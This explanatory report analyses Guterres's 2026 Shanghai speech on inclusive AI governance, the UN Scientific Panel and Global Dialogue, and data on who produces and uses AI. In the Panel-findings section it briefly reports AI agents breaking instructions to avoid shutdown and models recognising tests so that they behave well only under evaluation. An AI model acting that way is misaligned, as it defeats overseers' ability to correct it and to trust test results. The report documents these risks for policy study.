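# Guterres's call for inclusive global AI governance at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai

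## What did Guterres say in Shanghai, and what authority does he have?

On 17 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a speech in Shanghai about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. He argued that all of humanity should shape the technology and that a handful of countries or companies should not govern it. He set three priorities: AI capacity in developing countries, common approaches to safety, and environmental sustainability. As head of the UN's staff, Guterres can make proposals and bring governments together, but he cannot bind states or companies. His term ends on 31 December 2026.

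Guterres spoke at the opening ceremony of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which ran from 17 to 20 July. Chinese ministries and the Shanghai city government have held WAIC every year since 2018 as both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting. Guterres toured the exhibition and stopped at a Chinese start-up's stand, where a humanoid robot was assembling a paper windmill, as Zhang reported in *UN Secretary-General Guterres Explores China's AI Innovations at WAIC*. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to the official summary in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote, attending in person for the first time, as Vaid (2026) noted in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. *Wang Yi Meets with U.N.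 Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that Guterres also came to witness the signing of the agreement that founded WAICO, China's new intergovernmental AI organisation.

### The argument of the speech

In the official text of the speech (*Secretary-General*, 2026), Guterres began by calling AI potentially humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and one of its greatest risks. He devoted most of the rest to the opportunity. He expected AI to speed up medical research, improve teaching and farming, and create jobs, thereby advancing the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health, education and climate that UN members set themselves for 2030. But he did not expect the gains to spread without help. He said that one-third of humanity is still offline and that many countries lack connectivity, infrastructure or energy.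 Computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated, and hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment flow into AI while many developing countries receive "just a trickle". He warned that, on this course, AI could widen the gaps in income, opportunity and security between North and South.

That reasoning supports two conclusions, and Guterres ran them together. The first is that every nation needs to take part when governments discuss the rules. The second is that every country should have the skills, data and computing power to fit AI to its own needs. A government can attend every UN meeting and still rent all of its AI from abroad, and one with a good national computing centre may have no influence over how a foreign company tests its next model. The two are linked because a state that cannot run or examine an AI system has little to contribute when others negotiate about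 it. UN members had already joined them in 2024, in the non-binding Global Digital Compact. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a list of the Compact's AI commitments, includes a promise to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems.

Guterres introduced his three priorities as ways to let all countries benefit. On capacity, he asked for open models that countries can adapt, computing power they can afford, and training for users. He also asked governments to back two UN projects. The first is a network of national centres for cooperation on AI capacity-building. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. The second is a Global Fund for AI, on which he promised recommendations soon.

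Guterres's safety requests come closest to rule-making. He argued that AI systems that cross borders need international standards, so governments should agree on common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility, within governance "anchored in international law". He asked that humans keep control over "every life-and-death decision", and that nobody give a child an AI system before it has been proven safe. On sustainability, he called on every major AI company to disclose the full environmental footprint of its systems and to power them with renewables by 2030. He asked governments to make data centres use more renewable power every year and to include clean power for AI in their national energy plans.

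He praised China throughout. He called Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success", and he cited China as the main example of a country that already requires cleaner data centres. He did not mention the United States or say which countries make up the handful. Because China is itself one of the leading AI powers, his hosts could take this as criticism of Washington, while other governments could take it as criticism of Beijing as well.

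### The "handful" sentence and where it came from

The core of the speech is two sentences: "Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity", and then "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." Guterres said "governed", which means setting rules, rather than "controlled", which could also mean owning the models and the chips. On the official wording, he objected to a few actors making the rules for everyone, which is a narrower complaint than an objection to private ownership of AI. UN News' *Guterres* blurred this slightly by changing the phrase to "all of humanity" and making AI governance itself the thing that a handful cannot govern.

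The official text and the automatic transcript of the speech also differ on how much already exists. In the official text, Guterres said that the table "has now been built" through the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance, which had first met in Geneva eleven days earlier. The transcript, *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, has "is now being built". The two phrases sound alike, so the difference may be a transcription error. If the transcript is correct, he claimed less aloud than on paper, and the spoken claim is easier to defend after a single meeting.

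Guterres credited the principle to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which he said "made it clear", but neither of his two sentences appears in its preamble or thirteen guiding principles. The nearest passages are milder. In the first principle, member states called the inclusive participation of all states and other stakeholders the "cornerstone" of the agreement. In the sixth, they agreed that giving everyone a fair place in digital markets would mean "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The sixth principle concerns who profits, not who makes the rules, and the eleventh gives the private sector a recognised part in digital cooperation. Guterres was paraphrasing, and he turned separate commitments on participation and markets into a stronger statement about who may govern.

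Guterres had been developing the phrase for about two years. In September 2024 he told an earlier Shanghai forum, on AI capacity-building, that AI capacities were "concentrated in a handful of powerful companies – and even fewer countries" (Global Issues, *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says*, 2024). Later that month, when his advisory body on AI published its final report, he spoke of serious concerns about AI power in "a small group of countries and companies" (Guterres, in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). By February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he had moved from describing this concentration to demanding change. He said the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" and must not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026; transcript in Digital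 Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026). In Shanghai he said "governed" instead of "decided" and referred to companies instead of billionaires, which is less personal and covers Chinese firms as well as American ones.

The Geneva speech is a more telling comparison because Guterres gave it so soon before the one in Shanghai. On 6 July, he named four priorities in this order: safety, red lines on human rights, capacity, and transparency (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). By "transparency" he meant disclosure of AI's environmental footprint, which he called "sustainability" in Shanghai. In Shanghai, he also moved capacity from third place to first and reduced human rights from a separate priority to one short sentence under safety.

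| Subject | Geneva, 6 July | Shanghai, 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | A separate priority: AI must not entrench discrimination, and humans must decide in justice, healthcare and policing | One sentence on protecting human rights, under safety |
| Children | A Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies | One sentence on proving systems safe first |
| Weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons under international law | Human control over life-and-death decisions; no call for a ban |
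| Capacity | The Network of Centres and the Global Fund for AI | Both of these, plus open models and praise for China's open-source strategy |
| Environment | Companies disclose carbon, water and land use, with renewable power by 2030 | The same, plus clean power for AI in national energy plans |

The host may not be the only reason Guterres left out policing and discrimination in Shanghai. He was speaking in front of Xi Jinping and praised China, but the speech was also much shorter, and the conference's theme was partnership, which made capacity a natural subject to put first. He had set out the fuller list in public less than two weeks before and did not withdraw any of it. He changed only the emphasis, but that matters a good deal because his office works mainly by persuasion.

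### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

The Secretary-General "commands no armies and writes no laws", as the Bloomberg moderator of a town hall for candidates said, according to a United Nations transcript. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, makes him the chief administrative officer. He runs the secretariat, carries out the tasks member states give him, and reports to them every year. Article 99 also gives him the political power to bring before the Security Council any matter he believes threatens international peace and security. He could use this power to raise a danger from AI, but the Council would decide what to do, if anything.

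The rest of Guterres's authority is the freedom to act on his own initiative. Rebeca Grynspan, a candidate to succeed him, stressed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026) that a Secretary-General needs nobody's permission to use his "good offices", which means approaching the parties and trying to broker an agreement. Her example was the 2022 Black Sea grain initiative. The UN could not end the war in Ukraine, but it worked with regional governments and private firms so that Ukraine could ship grain during the fighting. On AI, Guterres has used the same freedom to appoint an advisory body, invite governments to nominate centres and ask companies for pledges, all of which depend on others agreeing.

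A General Assembly resolution carries more weight than a speech because the UN's 193 member states adopt it, each with one vote. It can create UN bodies and commit the UN's own budget, but it is only a recommendation to governments. The Global Digital Compact has this status. A treaty is binding, but only on the states that ratify it, and it normally applies to companies through the laws those states pass to implement it.

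Everything Guterres asked of companies in Shanghai is so far only a request in a speech, which they can ignore without legal penalty. One request was that AI companies disclose their energy, water and land use. If the General Assembly put this in a resolution, companies could still ignore it, but regulators and campaigners would have an agreed text to cite. If a treaty included it, the governments that ratified the treaty would have to make disclosure a legal duty, though companies outside their jurisdiction would not be bound.

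### Who comes next

As of 4 December 2026 nobody has been chosen to succeed him. The General Assembly makes the appointment on the Security Council's recommendation, under the Charter article and the 2025 resolution set out in the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. A candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains. China and the United States, whose cooperation Guterres's programme needs most, can therefore each block anyone they dislike. The Council held its tenth secret straw poll on 30 November. The leading results, from an Associated Press report in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), were these:

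| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough votes but faces two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh is one vote short of the required nine and faces one possible veto. The ballots do not show which permanent members objected, so nobody outside the Council can tell whether AI policy played a part. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has said that the Council may need "contingency plans". The Charter contains no rule for a deadlock (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats told the Associated Press that an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker.

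The candidates' views on AI are only partly known. The fullest comparison is Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, by Jérôme Crettol. His company sells AI tools for diplomacy, so he cares more about the UN's use of AI than about its rules for it. The article covers four early candidates but not Nusseibeh or Rodrigues Birkett. Grynspan is the closest to Guterres because she worries that AI will leave poorer countries behind. She has also used AI at the UN's trade and development agency, which she led through a 20 per cent cut in posts. Grossi, who heads the UN's nuclear agency, has called AI "in and by itself neutral" and has said relatively little about how to govern it. Two later entrants mentioned AI before the Assembly in August. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) reported that Olara Otunnu of Uganda spoke of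 AI's "unprecedented opportunities" and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador spoke of protecting human dignity.

Some of Guterres's projects depend more than others on who succeeds him. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) list the Child Safety Pledge, the Network of Centres, the Global Fund for AI and the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative among the work he leaves behind, and they call building on it a key task for the next Secretary-General. They are advocates from a policy group that had pressed the UN to create an international panel on AI. None of the four projects has the formal standing of the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created and which is due to meet again in New York in 2027 whoever is Secretary-General. The Fund needs the Assembly's backing and outside funding. The pledge and the transparency initiative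 are appeals from Guterres himself, and a successor with other interests could let them lapse without anyone's approval.

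## Which UN bodies give every country a say on AI?

The "table" in Guterres's Shanghai speech refers to two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, neither of which can make rules. Every country has a seat only at the Global Dialogue, a meeting of governments. The Scientific Panel is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI and do not represent governments.

### How governments agreed to create them

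Both bodies began as recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres formed this group in October 2023 to advise on international AI governance, and its members served in a personal capacity. They found hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and principles, but none with truly global reach. They proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a data-sharing framework and a small AI office inside the UN. They left open whether to create an international AI agency.

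The advisers took the idea of pairing a panel with a dialogue from climate diplomacy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews the science and governments then discuss it at the UN climate conference. But climate conferences negotiate under a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and no such treaty exists for AI.

Member states promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in the same month that the advisers published their final report. They took almost another year to agree on the terms. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington think tank. They call the outcome a "minimum common denominator". Many governments from the Global South stressed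 their sovereignty and their right to shape the Panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit. As a compromise, the experts answer to no government, but states appoint them through the General Assembly. The advisers had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks, but governments settled for one meeting a year.

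In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) set out its own membership, funding and limits. They differ from the Dialogue's in most respects:

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts from 37 countries | All UN member states, plus companies, civil society, academics and technical bodies |
| How they are chosen | The General Assembly appoints them for three years, on expertise, with a balance of gender and region | Governments send their own delegations; the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the 2026 session |
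| What it produces | A yearly report and shorter thematic briefs | Two days of discussion and a summary by the co-chairs |
| Who supports it | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or services | Switzerland hosted the first session; ITU and UNESCO coordinate the secretariat |
| What it may not do | Prescribe policy or cover military AI | Cover military AI; it also has no mandate to negotiate rules |

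Eight of the 40 experts come from African countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

The ban on military subjects matters because the same models have both civilian and military uses. In Geneva, Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but said that "AI does not respect that line", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He then spoke about autonomous weapons. The Panel kept to the limit, leaving out weapons altogether and the misuse of chemical and biological technology wherever it touches on military matters.

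### What the Panel found

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members first met in March and had about three months to write it. They reviewed existing research, without running experiments, in one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report reflects a "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. A fuller report will follow in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

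The Scientific Panel found that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly and that progress may be speeding up. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. These figures stop in spring 2026 and already understate what current models can do, a problem for any body that reports once a year.

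The Panel's members found that the benefits of AI depend heavily on how people use it. They cite a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than students without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, a problem the tutoring system largely avoided. Evidence on jobs is also mixed. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel could not say whether time saved on single tasks will lead to faster growth for whole economies.

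Its list of risks ranges from current harms to possible catastrophes. Researchers have linked chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. In cybersecurity, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such discoveries can help defenders repair software or attackers break in. The members also worried about AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. They found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They also found growing evidence that agents break their instructions, and in laboratory tests agents have done so to avoid being shut down. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the members judged the actual extent of the danger "poorly understood".

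The Panel was most critical of safeguards. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and decide, without outside verification, which level of risk is too high for release. Government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise a test, so their good behaviour during it is less reassuring. The members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that they rarely measure real-world effects. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma": they need evidence before they act, but may get it too late.

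Little of this was new to specialists. The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is Bengio, for the evidence dilemma and several of its own findings on control, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The range of countries behind the findings is new. Experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and 33 other countries broadly accepted them, and a government that distrusts American or European research may find them easier to use.

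The Scientific Panel's independence is open to question. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who helped draft its report answered to them on the content. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs refused to recommend policies because this would politicise the evidence. However, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and officials from UN agencies served as rapporteurs. The Panel also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and wrote that Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI "may help". Both remarks are mild, but they favour the UN, which created the Panel. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press on 8 July that the report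 does not establish the Panel's independence.

The Panel can also publish thematic briefs between its yearly reports. Its planned subjects include the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work.

### What happened in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the closing session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a co-chair gave higher figures of more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 member states, though some of those who registered may not have come. On either count, Guterres exaggerated when he told the opening session that "193 nations are stepping through it together", and on CADE's count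 about 30 UN members sent no delegation.

Before the meeting, the co-chairs spent six months consulting governments and others, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose replies ranked capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

The main product of the session is the Co-Chairs' Summary. The two ambassadors wrote it themselves, so it records what they heard and does not bind the governments that attended. An abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

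- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
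- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Almost any government could accept these four points, and their order is close to the one governments gave in the consultation. Capacity appears in the first two. None of the four covers common baselines for testing frontier models, which were part of the first priority in Guterres's opening speech.

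During the two days, speakers disagreed about which values should guide AI. One panellist argued that international human rights law should be the shared framework for all AI governance and that governments should "say that out loud". Russia's deputy digital minister promoted models trained on "national values" and offered to help other countries in ways that fit their own "cultural codes". He also complained that developers, cloud providers and chip makers restrict access to the best technology. Speakers also differed on how cautious to be. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom, while the American official, a White House adviser attending at working level, emphasised adoption and economic growth. A panellist who works with AI companies asked for rules that would help responsible firms deploy their products faster.

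### How many countries had been left out before?

The case for a universal forum rests partly on a count by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Those 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

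The choice of initiatives makes the contrast look sharper than it was. One is a statement by ministers of the G7, which consists of exactly those seven countries, so no other country could have joined every initiative. The advisers also left out regional agreements and the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The 118 countries that had no part in these mostly small groups may therefore still have discussed AI with other governments elsewhere.

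People have since used the number more loosely. In June 2026 Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, warned that 118 countries were absent from the international forums shaping the rules, according to iAfrica's *Morocco's UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance*. A later, broader claim attributed to Guterres is that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because every UN member had a chance to take part in the General Assembly's work on its AI resolutions.

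Guterres may have meant countries outside the seven initiatives, but his figure of 111 is hard to reconcile with the attendance in Geneva. By the advisers' count, 75 countries belonged to at least one initiative. If all 75 had attended, 88 of the 163 delegations would have come from countries that belonged to none. For the number to reach 111, nearly every country outside the initiatives must have attended while 23 of the 75 members did not, which is possible but unlikely. It is safer to say that at least 88 of the countries in Geneva had been outside all seven initiatives in 2024. That is still more than half of the delegations, and it supports his broader point that the Dialogue reached governments that the earlier groups had not.

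### Does a seat bring influence?

ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, promoted the Dialogue as a place where developing countries take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". They did have equal standing, but the claim about outcomes is weaker because the session produced nothing that governments had to agree on. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the mandate, which is to "discuss international cooperation", share best practices and "facilitate" open discussion. A country that attends can influence what others talk about, but it has no vote on how a company tests or releases a model.

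Senior UN figures have acknowledged that global agreement on AI is hard to reach. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an audience in Geneva asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She answered that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, told another panel that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

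Lack of expertise is another obstacle. The Scientific Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, said at the opening that effective participation requires skills, infrastructure, money and institutions as well as a place in the discussions.

Defenders of the Dialogue reply that it was never meant to legislate. They support it on grounds of legitimacy and shared evidence. Rules that a few rich countries write may fail elsewhere because other governments had no part in them, and a forum open to all can help avoid that. At a private meeting of experts in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers, more than one participant called Geneva the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction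 of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* called the session a welcome beginning and recommended ways to strengthen the second.

The argument from shared evidence is so far more convincing than the argument from legitimacy. A ministry without AI specialists can use the Panel's report immediately, even if governments never agree on rules. Legitimacy has value only if someone later uses the Dialogue to settle something. Caroli and Mande of CSIS took much the same view in 2025, calling the Dialogue more important as a signal of political will than for any immediate effect on regulation. They also thought American opposition greatly reduced its near-term relevance.

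Meanwhile, some practical decisions are moving to narrower groups. ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission first met in the week of the Dialogue. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust, and it cannot make rules either. Most governments have no seat on it, and neither do civil society groups or academics. Stokel-Walker reported that Sonia Livingstone, a member of the Scientific Panel, was among the signatories of an open letter of protest. He also found that engineers and officials were using technical standards bodies to write the benchmarks that may decide which systems count as safe. China is well organised for that work. A small country with one digital official may gain more by sending that person to a standards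 committee than to a plenary session.

The second session of the Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact. In Geneva, a co-chair asked governments to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to New York instead of restating principles. They will have the Panel's first full report to work from. The Dialogue's future is less secure than the Panel's, because its current mandate covers only this one further meeting, while the Panel's members serve for three years. The review of the Compact would be a natural occasion to extend the Dialogue's mandate.

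Guterres is already asking more of both bodies than their mandates provide for. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments must use the Dialogue and the Panel to build that cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His deadline falls about six months after the New York session, and governments would have to allow negotiations in the Dialogue before they could use it to meet that deadline.

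## Is AI really held by a handful of countries and companies?

AI production is at least as concentrated as Guterres suggested in Shanghai. AI use is much more widespread, and most users probably live in the Global South. Rule-making is less concentrated than production but more concentrated than use. Many governments have written AI policies, but few have much influence over the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Guterres combined claims about production, use and rule-making, which don't equally support his warning that AI could widen the gap between North and South.

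### Who is still offline?

Guterres got one number wrong when he said that one-third of humanity is offline, which would be about 2.7 billion people. ITU's latest estimate at the time was 2.2 billion, or about a quarter. In November 2026 ITU lowered its 2025 figure to 2.1 billion and estimated that 2 billion people, or 24 per cent, were offline in 2026.

The error does little to weaken his argument, because the gap behind the world average is very large. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use the internet, against 32 per cent in low-income countries. Most people who are offline live within reach of a signal. ITU estimates that networks of 3G or better cover 97 per cent of the world's population, which leaves about 250 million people without coverage, roughly an eighth of those offline. High prices and a lack of devices or skills keep many of the others offline. In the least developed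 countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of average income, three times the usual affordability target. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

Connection quality differs even more. 5G networks reach 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones. A text chatbot needs little bandwidth, but tools that work with video or large files need much more.

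Guterres also mentioned gaps in energy access but gave no figure. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity among the main constraints on AI adoption across regions, along with poor connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions.

### Who makes AI?

The best figures on production come from two organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates where AI chips go and who owns them, and summarises its findings in *Geopolitics of AI*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, also covers investment, models and researchers. Stanford takes its data on chips and models from Epoch, so the two sources are not independent on those subjects.

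| Layer | Finding | Period | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute | End of 2025 | Stanford HAI, using estimates from company revenue, filings and analysts' reports |
| Location of compute | 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China | Since 2022 | Epoch AI, using customs records and data on domestic production |
| Ownership of compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI, using data on chip purchases |
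| Private investment | $285.9 billion in the United States | 2025 | Stanford HAI, excluding government spending |
| Notable models | United States 50, China 30, South Korea 5 | 2025 | Stanford HAI, using a list that Epoch's researchers select by hand |

Manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia designs. Two South Korean companies and one American company lead in the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC now makes some Nvidia chips in Arizona, but they still go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. The "handful of countries" therefore includes Taiwan and South Korea, and even the United States cannot make its most advanced AI hardware alone.

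China is in a weaker position. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* noted in April that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute within China, because tighter American export controls had interrupted Nvidia's official sales there.

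AI infrastructure can be located in one country and owned by a company from another. If Microsoft builds a data centre in Malaysia, customs records count its chips as Malaysian imports, while ownership data count them as an American company's. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and compares where companies have their headquarters with where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, but only one is held by a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov caution that neither hosting production nor being home to a company's headquarters gives a government control by itself.

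Epoch could trace the location of chips because nearly all advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan, and trade records show where they go next. The American share is still rising and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful. All other countries together have received about 18 per cent of the compute since 2022.

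Customs data are least reliable when buyers hide their purchases, as with chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Even the highest estimate would leave China far behind the United States.

Counts of data centres are a poor substitute for these estimates, because they ignore size and most data centres were not built for AI. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but Germany and Britain each have more than China's 449. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres operating or under construction. One Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's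 largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The five American companies own 71 per cent of AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most of them rent some of it to customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest selects social media posts and advertisements or serves smaller AI companies. A company in Kenya can in principle rent some of this capacity, but it may have to compete with much richer customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept expanding their compute a third faster than the world as a whole, their combined share would double in two and a half years.

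Investment is even more lopsided. The Next Web (2026) reported from the Stanford data that China attracted $12.4 billion in private AI investment in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American total, while California alone attracted $218 billion. These figures leave out state funding, so they probably understate China's effort. State funding would add little to the American total, since the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, less than one month of US private investment at the 2025 rate. Guterres gave no number for the "trickle" that he said reaches many developing countries, but the word seems fair given how much of the money goes to California.

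Frontier models come mainly from the United States and China. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models of 2025 that Epoch lists as notable, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Europe produced two. Epoch chooses models for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so its list misses many systems built for a local language or a single task. But when Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute in Epoch's database by country, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

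China achieves a lot with its smaller resources. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). But Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Expertise is the least concentrated part of AI production. The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, and had 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. Guterres was right that expertise "remains concentrated" if he meant that poor countries have little of it, but unlike chips, it is spreading among richer countries.

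### Who uses AI?

About one in five people aged 15 to 64, or roughly a billion people, used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft estimates this share every quarter for 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It rose from 17.8 per cent in the first quarter to 18.8 per cent in the second, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported.

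Adoption differs widely between countries, and not only between rich and poor ones. These are some of the second-quarter figures in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), with Thailand's from InfoQuest:

| Economy or group | Share of working-age people using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
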